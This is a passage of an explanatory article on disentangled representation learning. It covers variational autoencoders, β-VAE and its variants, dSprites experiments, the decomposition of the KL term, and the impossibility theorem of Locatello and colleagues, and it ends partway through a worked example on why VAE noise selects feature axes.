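# Disentangled representation learning: Gaussian-aligned features, human concepts and interpretability

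## What a disentangled representation is

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a neural network so that each of its internal features carries information about one property of the input and as little as possible about anything else. In a network for photographs of faces, one feature would track the direction the head faces, another the brightness of the skin, and another the length of the hair. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which sets out ten challenges for that field, notes that a standard network may scatter information about any one concept across its whole internal space. A person who looks at a single feature then learns almost nothing, even if the network performs very well.

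### Encoder, decoder and code

Most attempts to learn such features without labels start from the autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder computes a short list of numbers, the code, from an input such as an image. The decoder computes an image from the code. Training adjusts both networks together until the output resembles the input. Since the code is far shorter than the image (ten numbers, say, against some four thousand pixels), training can succeed only if the code keeps the information that matters for reconstructing the image. Each coordinate of the code is a feature, also called a latent feature because the data contain only the images, not their codes.

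This arrangement does not determine how the codes of different images lie relative to one another. In a plain autoencoder, they may collapse into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). A code from one of these regions is unlike those used to train the decoder, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a sensible image.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which differs from an ordinary autoencoder in two ways. First, its encoder assigns each image a Gaussian distribution of codes, called the posterior, instead of a single code. The encoder computes a mean and a spread for each feature, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a random sample of the posterior. Second, the training loss adds a KL term to the reconstruction error. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler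 divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The KL term penalizes the divergence of each image's posterior from the standard Gaussian, written N(0, I), which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates.

The two parts of the loss conflict. The penalty would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same cloud, N(0, I), but then the code would carry no information and the decoder could not reconstruct the image. Reconstruction alone favours shrinking each cloud to a point, which brings back the plain autoencoder. Since every informative feature adds to the penalty, training keeps a feature informative only where it reduces the reconstruction loss by at least as much. The remaining features become pure noise. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the encoder and decoder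 as two coupled models, with the encoder an approximate inverse of the decoder. This description is useful for what follows, where the question is always whether the encoder recovers, from an image, the things that went into making it.

### Generative factors and concepts

Answering that question requires images made in a fully known way. The usual choice is dSprites, a data set that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published as a "unit test" of disentanglement, borrowing the programmer's term for a small check on one piece of software. Each image is 64 pixels square and shows one white heart, oval or square on a black background. The shape comes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (The official description lists colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is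 white.) Because the set includes every combination equally often, knowing a shape's size gives no clue to its position or any other factor.

The generative factors of dSprites are shape, size, rotation and the two position coordinates. A generative factor is a property that someone, or some process in the world, varied to produce the data, whereas a concept is a property that people have a name for. The two coincide almost perfectly in dSprites, which is convenient but a little misleading, because they can differ in other data. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a ripe apple. The factors behind its appearance are biological processes in the tree that most people know nothing about, while "redness", which everyone understands, is not one of the causes. Conversely, a colour-blind observer lacks a concept for some wavelengths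 of light that helped produce the image.

Even when people understand all the factors in the data, there can be more than one valid way to divide them up. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of a ball on a field. Two coordinates along the sides describe its position completely, and so do a distance and an angle from a fixed point. The dSprites dataset uses coordinates along the sides. A network that learned distance and angle instead would lose no information, but its features would look mixed when judged against the dSprites factors.

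A representation is disentangled when each feature responds to changes in one generative factor and hardly at all to changes in the others; otherwise it is entangled. This definition closely follows the one in *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), the paper that began the Gaussian line of work. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) points out that no single formal definition is accepted by everyone. It gives the common intuition the other way round, that a change in one factor should change one feature. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) still uses that form. The two versions are not equivalent, and an actual trained network shows why.

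In the year before the release of dSprites, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained a VAE with ten features on these same 737,280 shapes, with the weight on the KL term raised to 4. Five features became informative. One followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while the other two followed rotation and seem to hold the cosine and sine of the angle. The remaining five features stayed at uninformative noise. Each rotation feature responds mainly to one factor, so the representation largely meets the first definition. But turning the sprite changes both rotation features, so the representation fails the second version. Shape got no feature of its own, but it affects the rotation features. Over a full turn they go through one cycle for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, in line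 with each figure's symmetry, so the angle can't be read from them without knowing the shape. Higgins and colleagues call the result good though not perfect, which seems fair. When they removed the KL term by setting its weight to zero, the same network produced a dense code with the factors mixed together.

### Losing the meaning and keeping the information

An entangled code need not be a poor one. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, make the point with three attributes of a face: azimuth *a* (how far the head turns to the side), skin brightness *s* and hair length *h*. Suppose that an ideal encoder gives each attribute a feature of its own. Now replace the three features with these:

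- feature 1 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*s* + 0.61*h*
- feature 2 = 0.25*a* + 0.75*s* − 0.61*h*
- feature 3 = −0.61*a* + 0.61*s* + 0.50*h*

Geometrically, this is only a rotation of the three-dimensional space in which the codes lie. It loses no information, because a decoder can reverse the rotation and then rebuild every image exactly as before. But individual features no longer have a meaning of their own. A value of 0.75 on feature 1 could come from a head turned by one unit, from skin three units brighter than average, from hair about 1.2 units longer, or from any number of combinations of these. In a latent traversal, a row of images in which one feature changes while the others stay fixed, the head would turn, the skin lighten and the hair grow all at once.

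A standard Gaussian does not by itself rule out entangled features. It is the same in every direction, so if the original three features follow N(0, I), the rotated three do too, and they are also independent. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) shows this on pictures of a simple room, with a code in which one feature sets the colour of the wall and another the colour of the floor. Rotating the two axes leaves the features statistically independent, but changing either one then changes both colours. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that, without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can distinguish the disentangled code from entangled versions of it using unlabelled data alone.

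Something very similar happens in networks that have neither a decoder nor a Gaussian. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the internal representation of image classifiers in which some units had come to match concepts that people recognise. After the rotation, the units largely stopped matching those concepts, but the representation still separated the classes just as well. Neither accuracy nor reconstruction quality, then, indicates whether people can interpret the features.

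### What an inspector would gain

Suppose a classifier accepts a photograph of a red sports car and someone wants to know why. A common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the decision. Marconato and colleagues observe that these pixels don't show whether the decision depended on the object being a car, being red or being sporty, so they don't indicate what would happen with a red van. With a separate feature for each property, one could find out by checking which features the decision used.

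A person inspecting a network's features needs something close to a one-to-one match between features and concepts. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes the aim of disentanglement this way. People have trouble deciding which of their own concepts a feature corresponds to if it blends colour and shape, and they have to find every relevant feature if a concept is spread over forty of them.

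Separate features also make simple rules robust. Higgins and colleagues, in the β-VAE paper, imagine a program that draws a small green apple from independent settings for shape, colour and size. A classifier that uses only the shape feature will do as well on a big red apple as on a small green one, and it can be simple enough for a person to follow. This argument assumes that one already has disentangled features. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* accepts that the features of such generative models are interpretable, but says nobody has shown them to be consistently useful for later tasks in practice.

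### Independent, faithful, understood

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating three claims about a set of features: that they are statistically independent, that each tracks one factor, and that people understand them. Independence is a property of the features alone, so one can estimate it without knowing what the images show. Whether a feature tracks one factor depends on how the data were generated, so checking this requires knowing the factors. The third claim can be true for some people and false for others.

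Features can be independent without tracking anything in particular, as in the rotated face code. In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues note that principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two older statistical techniques, readily produce independent features, but that these features do not generally match the generative factors and so may mean nothing to a reader.

Features can also track concepts without being independent of each other. Simon and colleagues note that hair length and gender are different concepts but are correlated in photographs of people. Two features that faithfully represented them would therefore be correlated too, and a training method that forced features to be independent would make them less faithful. In the causal account that Marconato and colleagues adopt, disentanglement depends on what happens under intervention. If one could lengthen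 the hair in a picture and change nothing else, the gender feature should stay the same. The difference between faithful and independent features doesn't appear in dSprites, because its factors are independent by construction.

Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is not enough for interpretability as they define it. Suppose a feature depends only on the sprite's size, but its values are in a jumbled order, with 4 for the smallest size, 1 for the next and 6 for the one after. The feature is perfectly disentangled, but a person who turned the size up and watched the value jump about would struggle to say what it represented. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require the feature to rise steadily or fall steadily as the factor increases. The observer must also know the concept, and most patients, unlike doctors, don't know what "intraepithelial" means.

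Higgins and colleagues reported a less artificial case in 2016. They trained a VAE on images of an amoeba-like figure with four arms. They had coupled the arm lengths in pairs, so two hidden factors determined all four. The network learned one feature for each factor, plus another that acted as a switch between two halves of one factor's range. These features describe reasonably well how the images were generated, but a person looking at the figure sees four arms, and no feature represents a single arm.

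A standard Gaussian has independent coordinates, so aligning features with it encourages them to be independent. Zhu and colleagues note that research without labels has commonly used independence, along with the amount of information in the code, as a proxy for disentanglement, and has rarely tried to model interpretability itself. To claim that Gaussian features are ones people understand, a researcher must still justify the steps from independence to disentanglement and from disentanglement to interpretability.

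### Two ways to train for it

The first approach keeps the VAE but pushes its features harder toward the Gaussian. In the β-VAE, Higgins and colleagues multiply the KL term by a weight β greater than 1, which increases the penalty on every informative feature. They hypothesized that this would make the network find the most compact description of the images, and that if at least some of the factors behind the data are independent, this description would give each of those factors its own feature. Training needs no labels, but the method returns only numbered features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one does.

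The second approach, from *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017), modifies an ordinary convolutional image classifier and uses neither a Gaussian nor a decoder. In such a classifier, small pattern detectors called filters scan the picture, and each produces a map of where it responded. Normally, a filter in the upper layers may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. Zhang and colleagues add a loss to each upper-layer filter that rewards it for responding to a single region, and only in images of a single category, so that it comes to detect one object part, such as the head. Training uses the usual category labels but no annotation of parts. Their stated motivation is that people will not fully trust a network, however accurate, unless it is clear which patterns its decisions are based on.

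The two therefore differ rather a lot in what counts as a feature that carries one concept. A β-VAE feature varies continuously, as size or azimuth does, and is judged by whether it matches a factor that varied in the data. A part filter marks whether and where something is present, and it succeeds if people recognise that thing as a part. Only the β-VAE pushes its features towards a standard Gaussian, so evidence about part filters does not support aligning features with a Gaussian.

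After training either kind of network, researchers have to name its features, for instance by feeding in images with known annotations and finding the feature that changes with each annotation. They then measure how well each feature represents only its own factor or part. A good score doesn't show that people can use the features, so researchers also test the names with human subjects, who try to say what a feature does or predict what the network will do. Finally, they test the features on new data, because a feature that represented only one factor in the training images may not do so elsewhere. For example, a feature named "size" from tests on centred sprites may also encode position when the sprites move towards the corners, a fault known as concept leakage.

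## Training features to match a standard Gaussian

The β-VAE differs from an ordinary VAE in one number, the weight β on the KL term. Higgins and colleagues derive this weight from a constrained problem. They look for the encoder and decoder that reconstruct the images best while every posterior stays within a set distance of the standard Gaussian. Write x for an image, z for a code, q(z|x) for the posterior that the encoder assigns to the image, and p(x|z) for the probability that the decoder gives the image when it receives the code. The problem is then to

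maximise E[log p(x|z)], subject to KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)) < ε

where E stands for the average over all images and over codes sampled from their posteriors. Since a posterior can carry information about its image only by departing from N(0, I), the limit ε acts as an information budget.

### From a budget to a price

Lagrange's method, the usual tool for such problems, replaces the limit with a price. Every unit of KL divergence above ε now costs β units of the objective:

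F = E[log p(x|z)] − β(KL − ε)

Neither β nor ε is negative, so dropping the constant βε leaves a lower bound on F. This bound is what β-VAE training maximises:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. β and ε are two ways of specifying the same constraint. At the solution of the original problem, β equals the rate at which the best possible reconstruction improves as ε increases, so a larger β corresponds to a smaller ε. Higgins and colleagues had no formula for the right β, because the right ε depends on the data and the network architecture, so they had to find β by trial.

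### One training step

On dSprites, with ten features, a single step of training goes as follows.

1. The program draws a small batch of images, say 64.
2. For each image the encoder computes twenty numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the ten features.
3. For each feature the program draws a random number e from N(0, 1) and sets z = μ + σe. This is a sample from the posterior, but the randomness comes from outside the network, so z still varies smoothly with μ and σ, and the program can calculate how a small change in either would alter the loss.
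4. From the ten values of z, the decoder computes the probability that each of the 4,096 pixels is white. The reconstruction loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each pixel's true value, summed over the pixels.
5. The program adds β times the KL term and adjusts the weights of both networks slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Training repeats this several hundred thousand times.

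### Why some features go silent

The KL term has a simple formula here, because both the posterior and N(0, I) treat the features separately. Each feature contributes

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and the contributions add up. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose that for some image one feature has μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.04, a narrow posterior well away from zero. It costs about 2.25 nats, half of that for lying off centre and half for being narrow. Another feature has μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.98, which is almost N(0, 1) already. It costs about 0.001 nats.

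At β = 4 the first feature adds about 9 nats to the loss for this image. To offset that, it would have to make the decoder's probability for the image about 8,000 times higher, compared with about 10 times in an ordinary VAE. Keeping the feature lowers the total loss only if, averaged over the images, it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it adds. Otherwise the loss is lower with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, where the feature adds nothing to the loss, so training moves it to those values and it stops carrying information about the image.

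The five silent features in the dSprites network arose this way, and they are identifiable by their near-zero KL terms. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) describe each feature as a noisy channel whose capacity can grow only if the means spread out or the posteriors narrow. Both changes raise the KL term, so a feature cannot stay informative without incurring a KL penalty.

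This helps someone who has to name the features, because fewer are left to examine and the KL term ranks them. Burgess and colleagues also trained two networks on pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four features, and changing one of the four sometimes made the dot jump or appear twice. At β = 150 the network used two features, and changing either one moved the dot smoothly. But the same mechanism can also turn off features that a person would have wanted. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) calls this over-pruning and notes that researchers often treat β as the setting that controls it.

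### What becomes Gaussian

Matching a standard Gaussian means bringing the aggregate posterior, the mixture of the posteriors for all images, close to N(0, I). If each image's posterior matched N(0, I), the code would carry no information about the image. A useful posterior is narrow and, for most images, centred away from zero.

For a single feature, the variance of the pool is the average of σ² plus the variance of the means. Suppose σ² is 0.04 for every image and the means follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.96. The pooled feature then follows N(0, 1) exactly, although the distribution for each image has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The KL term still averages 1.61 nats per image, all of which is information about which image produced the code.

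Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that the averaged KL term always splits into the information that a code carries about its image and the gap between the aggregate posterior and N(0, I). The gap could in principle shrink to zero without making the model less powerful, but in practice it often doesn't. They trained ordinary VAEs on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With two features, the gap was only 0.21 nats out of an average KL term of 7.41, but it rose to 8.35 out of 19.17 with ten features and 9.53 out of 20.2 with twenty. In the two larger networks, the information part was close to its ceiling of 11 nats, the amount needed to pick out one image among 60,000.

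The aggregate posterior was therefore close to Gaussian with two features, but hardly close with ten. A larger β puts more weight on both parts. A large enough β closes the gap completely by making every posterior N(0, I), but the code then carries no information about the input. A good fit to the Gaussian is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training has succeeded.

### Faces and chairs

Higgins and colleagues tested the β-VAE on pictures much richer than dSprites and judged the results mainly from latent traversals. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they used 32 features and β = 250. Separate features controlled head rotation, expression, hairstyle, skin colour and image saturation. Another turned an elderly man into a younger woman. It changed the picture smoothly and consistently, but it combined two concepts, age and gender.

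The ordinary VAE mixed far more attributes together in single features. Its feature for turning the head also changed the expression, the gender and whether the person wore glasses. The feature for expression also changed hairstyle, skin colour and identity, and the one for the fringe also coded for baldness and head size.

On computer-drawn chairs, the β-VAE with β = 5 had separate features for the viewing angle, the width of the chair and the style of its legs, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed width with the other two. The β-VAE's decoder could also draw an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination absent from the data set. This supports the use of separate features, since the network had evidently not just memorised whole chairs. The difference between the two models was smaller on computer-generated 3D faces, at β = 20. The ordinary VAE also separated lighting from the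 up-and-down tilt of the head, and did poorly only on turning the head to the side.

These traversals show that training without labels can produce features that people recognise, but not how often it does so. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that a fair comparison by eye would require inspecting traversals for many images, training runs and points in training, which takes too long and relies too much on the judge. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing β for unlabelled data by looking at the traversals, which selects for intelligible features. However, on dSprites, where the factors are known, the β-VAE scored far higher than the ordinary VAE on a measure that Higgins and colleagues devised.

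### Choosing β

Values of β such as 250 and 5 differ so much partly because the reconstruction loss is a sum over the N values in an image, while the KL term is a sum over the M features. Higgins and colleagues therefore compare settings by β·M/N, which for their network sizes is about 0.01 for dSprites, 0.04 for the chairs, 0.16 for the 3D faces and 0.65 for CelebA. These settings still differ by a factor of more than sixty, so a value that worked on one data set doesn't reliably predict what will work on another. For a fixed architecture, they found that codes with more features needed a higher β even after this correction.

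As β increases, the disentanglement score first rises and then falls. When β is too low, the code has spare capacity and the network is under little pressure to use it efficiently. When β is too high, fewer features remain in use than there are factors, so the network has to combine several factors in one feature or drop some.

Image quality suffers even near the top of the curve. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, measured a reconstruction error per pixel on dSprites of 0.0017 for the ordinary VAE, 0.0032 at β = 4 and 0.0113 at β = 60. At β = 60 the model separated the factors much better than at β = 4, but every sprite it produced looked like a "hazy blob".

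The loss adds up reconstruction error over pixels, so encoding a factor that changes few pixels reduces it only slightly. Such a factor is among the first the model drops, even if it matters to the people reading the features. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE trained on dSprites that captured horizontal and vertical position and size but ignored rotation. On CelebA, Kumar and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict facial attributes from the code. As β rose from 1 to 8, its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.7% for wavy hair but stayed at about 90% for a fringe.

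Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, study why disentanglement scores fall at high β. They use a model simple enough for proofs, in which the data, encoder and decoder are all linear with Gaussian noise. They prove that for any β above 1, repeatedly applying the equations that an optimum must satisfy shrinks the encoder's response to the image to zero. The code then carries no information about the factors, and common disentanglement scores fall to zero. Vu, Wan and Wei therefore attribute low scores at high β to this loss of information.

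Real networks are less fragile than this, as the five informative features on dSprites at β = 4 show. The decoder probably explains much of the difference. In the linear model it also learns its own noise level, so each nat of information reduces the reconstruction loss by exactly one nat, and encoding it is never worthwhile if the penalty is larger than that. On dSprites, the first few nats about position reduce the loss by far more than the penalty they add, because drawing a sprite a few pixels out of place makes most of its pixels wrong. Vu and colleagues propose adding a second reconstruction penalty, the squared error times a weight λ. In their tests on dSprites and two sets of 3D scenes, this kept the scores stable over a much wider range of β.

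Studies disagree on whether raising β above 1 helps. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, trained 100 networks per setting on dSprites and saw no gain from a higher β with the standard Gaussian. Scores varied widely between networks that differed only in their random start. Kim and Mnih used the same images and metric and got their best β-VAE results at β = 4. *L-VAE* (2025), which adjusts β during training, reports that on MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm images, the score fell as β rose, and values below 1 could do better. It also found that other training settings mattered, which may explain why these results disagree.

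Mathieu and colleagues give a reason to expect β to do little for disentanglement. They prove that, apart from a change of scale in the code, training a β-VAE is the same as training an ordinary VAE with an added reward for wide posteriors. β therefore mainly makes the posteriors of different images overlap more. With too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which similar images may lie far apart, and with too much, it contains hardly any information about the image. The reward stays the same when the code is rotated, so it doesn't favour one factor per feature.

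### The three parts of the KL term

Why should separating the factors cost image quality in the first place? The answer is in the split that Hoffman and Johnson found, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took one step further. Let q(z) be the aggregate posterior and q(zⱼ) the pooled distribution of feature j alone. For any image and code,

log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

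where p is the standard Gaussian. The equation holds because the added terms cancel and because p(z) is a product over features. Averaging over all images and codes turns the left side into the averaged KL term and the right side into three quantities:

- the mutual information between image and code, which is how much a code reveals about the image it came from;
- the total correlation, which is zero when the features are independent and grows with any dependence between them;
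- the per-feature KL, which is how far each pooled feature lies from N(0, 1).

The last two together make up Hoffman and Johnson's gap, but they measure different things. For example, if two features each follow N(0, 1) but have a correlation of 0.8, their per-feature KL is zero. Their total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats, by the formula for Gaussians in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020).

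A β-VAE multiplies all three quantities by β. Kim and Mnih trace the blurred images to the first, mutual information, because penalizing it reduces the information the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. If independence separates the factors, one could penalize dependence more heavily without increasing the penalty on mutual information. Three methods from 2017 and 2018 do this in different ways. The table shows the weight each puts on the three quantities.

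| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-feature KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus a penalty on correlations | 1, plus a penalty on variances other than 1 |

### Penalising dependence between features

FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) and β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) have the same objective when β = 1 + γ, but they estimate the total correlation differently. Calculating it exactly would require the posteriors of the entire data set at every step.

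Kim and Mnih avoid this problem by taking a batch of codes and shuffling the values of each feature separately, so that a shuffled code might combine the first feature of one image with the second feature of another. This preserves each feature's distribution but removes any dependence between features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If D is the probability it assigns to a code being real, the average of log [D / (1 − D)] over real codes estimates the total correlation. If the features are independent, real and shuffled codes are indistinguishable, so D is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. In their tests, the estimate was consistently below the true value, but the true value still fell during training, and a higher γ reduced it further.

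Chen and colleagues estimate q(z) without the extra network, using the posteriors of the images in the current batch. A plain average over randomly chosen images would be far too low, because a random image's posterior usually has almost no density at the code in question. They therefore always include the image that produced the code and adjust the weights to account for this. The estimate is still biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

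Both methods improved the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction. On dSprites, at about the same reconstruction error, Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score averaged 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for the β-VAE, over ten runs each. On a set of 3D shapes, their top scores were similar, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error. Neither method reliably captured the sprite's shape. Kim and Mnih attributed this partly to the Gaussian, because a continuous feature is a poor fit for a factor with three discrete values.

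Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE gained more from a high β than the β-VAE did. On the chairs, β-TCVAE found two properties that the β-VAE had missed, the material and the rotation of swivel legs. It probably captured these subtle details because its milder penalty lets more information through. On CelebA it found 15 attributes, although some of them shared a feature. For example, one feature added a moustache when moved in one direction and glasses when moved in the other, so naming it after the moustache would describe only half of what it does.

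Kumar and colleagues' DIP-VAE is simpler. It calculates the covariance matrix of the features over a batch and penalises its distance from the identity matrix, the covariance of N(0, I). One version applies the penalty to the posterior means and the other to the sampled codes. The first version pushes the variance of every feature's means towards 1, so no feature can go silent. On dSprites, with ten features for five factors, the network split factors across several features. The second version allows silent features because noise can supply the variance. At its strongest setting, it scored 0.525 on Kumar and colleagues' own measure, close to the 0.550 of the β-VAE at β = 60, and had a lower reconstruction error (0.0079 against 0.0113).

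Covariance captures only part of the dependence between features. For example, two features might hold the cosine and sine of an angle, as the rotation features on dSprites seem to. Over a full turn their correlation is zero, and with the right scale their covariance matrix is the identity, but knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other. Penalizing total correlation would therefore discourage this sensible representation of rotation, while penalizing covariance would not.

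In Chen and colleagues' experiments with β-TCVAE, settings with a lower total correlation, meaning more independent features, had clearly higher disentanglement scores. The relation was weaker for the β-VAE. But these are averages over 40 runs, and individual runs varied so much that about half of those with β-TCVAE could still score poorly. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, because if all features but one carry no information, the total correlation is zero, yet the remaining feature may still mix several factors.

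The role of the mutual information term is also unsettled. Chen and colleagues removed it from the loss and saw no significant difference, which suggests that it neither helps nor hurts disentanglement much. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes its role as controversial. The ranking of the methods is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues report that FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites with fully connected networks, whereas Kim and Mnih had used convolutional ones.

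### Raising the capacity gradually

Burgess and colleagues addressed the blurred images differently, by keeping the KL term whole but changing how much of it the network could use as training progressed. Their idea came from asking what a network would encode first if it had very little capacity. To find out, they gave a simplified model the true factors of each dSprites image and let it learn how much noise to add to each factor. They then slowly raised the total KL term.

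With less than about 5 nats, the model used them all to encode the two positions, split equally, and its reconstructions were blurs in the right place. It began to encode size at around 6 nats. By 15.4 nats the reconstructions also had the right shape, and by 23.8 nats the right rotation. The model began to encode each factor once an extra nat for it reduced reconstruction loss more than an extra nat for the factors already encoded.

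The training method built on this result replaces the fixed price with a moving target:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL − C|

C is the number of nats the code should use, and γ is 1,000, large enough to hold the KL term close to C. On dSprites, C rises steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and on CelebA it rises to 50. This resembles the information budget of the original problem, except that the budget now grows. Early in training, it is so small that only the most valuable factors get a feature. By the end, it is large enough for sharp images. Ideally, the features already in use keep encoding the same factors while other features encode new ones.

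This worked well on a version of dSprites with coloured sprites. Of the ten features, five followed vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three followed colour, and two were unused. Shape now had its own feature, which it had lacked in the earlier β-VAE, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines the capacity target C with a weight β and a separate term for the structure across features, so that one objective controls both how much information the features carry and how they divide it.

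Burgess and colleagues support their method with traversals and give no scores, so it is hard to tell how reliable it is. They also trained it on the 3D chairs, where each feature changed one or a few qualities, such as the viewing angle, the size or the style of the back. But nobody had listed the factors of those chairs in advance, and Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the disentangled features should be.

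## Why the features line up with meaningful factors, when they do

The β-VAE and its successors all pull the code towards N(0, I), and on data such as dSprites many of their features follow a single factor. The Gaussian alone cannot explain this, because an entangled code, such as the rotated face code, fits it equally well. The Gaussian density at a code z is

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−½‖z‖²)

where d is the number of features and ‖z‖ is the distance of the code from the origin. The density depends only on this distance, which a rotation leaves unchanged. A penalty that only compares the distribution of the codes with N(0, I) therefore has the same value for a disentangled code and for any rotated copy of it.

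Rolínek and colleagues prove that this symmetry extends to the whole VAE objective if the posteriors can take any shape. Rotating the latent space does not change the reconstruction loss, because the decoder can undo the rotation. It does not change the KL term either, because the prior is the same in every direction.

### The impossibility theorem

Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution does not help in general. Locatello and colleagues prove the following. Let z have d > 1 independent features, so that its density is a product, p(z) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the range of z onto itself such that

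- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

None of these derivatives is zero, so changing any one feature of z changes every feature of f(z), which means the two codes are completely entangled with each other.

For a Gaussian, a rotation whose matrix contains no zeros is enough. With two features,

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ, z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ)

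works for every angle θ that is not a multiple of 90°, which already gives infinitely many maps. Other distributions need two extra steps. One stretches each feature separately until it follows N(0, 1), then rotates, then undoes the stretching. The stretching never mixes features, so all the mixing comes from the rotation. This works even for two features spread evenly over a square, where a plain rotation would visibly tilt the square.

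Now suppose a generator g produces images from the factors z. A second generator could take f(z) as its input, undo f and then apply g, and it would produce each image as often as the first does. Someone who has only the images cannot tell which generator produced them, but any code that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z).

The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, so it does not show that learning without labels must fail on a particular data set. Real data may have a structure that rules out most of the alternatives. The theorem does show that success requires an inductive bias in the method, so that it returns a particular solution out of infinitely many, and another in the data, so that this solution is the right one. Labels, or pairs of images known to share a factor, could also settle the choice. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state their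 biases openly. In their comparison of more than 12,000 models, the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

Nobody deliberately gave the VAE a bias towards particular axes. It has one all the same.

### How the noise chooses the axes

The encoder of a VAE computes a mean and a spread for each feature but no correlations between features, so the covariance matrix of each posterior is diagonal. The cloud of codes for one image is therefore an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the feature axes. The encoder could not produce the same cloud turned by 30° unless it was perfectly round. The symmetry argument depends on those tilted clouds, so it fails for the VAE that people actually train. Rolínek and colleagues assume that the diagonal form became standard because it is easy to compute, which is why the title of their paper ends with "(by Accident)".

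Their explanation of what this restriction does begins by splitting the reconstruction error in two. One part remains even if the decoder receives the posterior mean. The other comes from the noise, since the decoder receives a random sample near the mean. For small noise, the decoder is roughly linear around the mean, and its Jacobian J describes it there. Column j of this matrix, written cⱼ, lists how much each pixel changes per unit of feature j. Because the noise in different features is uncorrelated, the average squared error that it causes is

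Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²

Less noise means less error, but it also means a higher KL term. For an informative feature with a narrow posterior, the part of the KL term that depends on σⱼ is almost entirely −ln σⱼ. Holding the KL term constant therefore holds the product of the σⱼ constant, and training has to divide a limited amount of precision among the features. (The approximation is a good one. In a β-VAE with ten features on dSprites, it stayed within 3% of the true KL term for the last 90% of training.)

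Rolínek and colleagues work through an example with two features, x and y, and an output of three numbers, which one can think of as an image with three pixels:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

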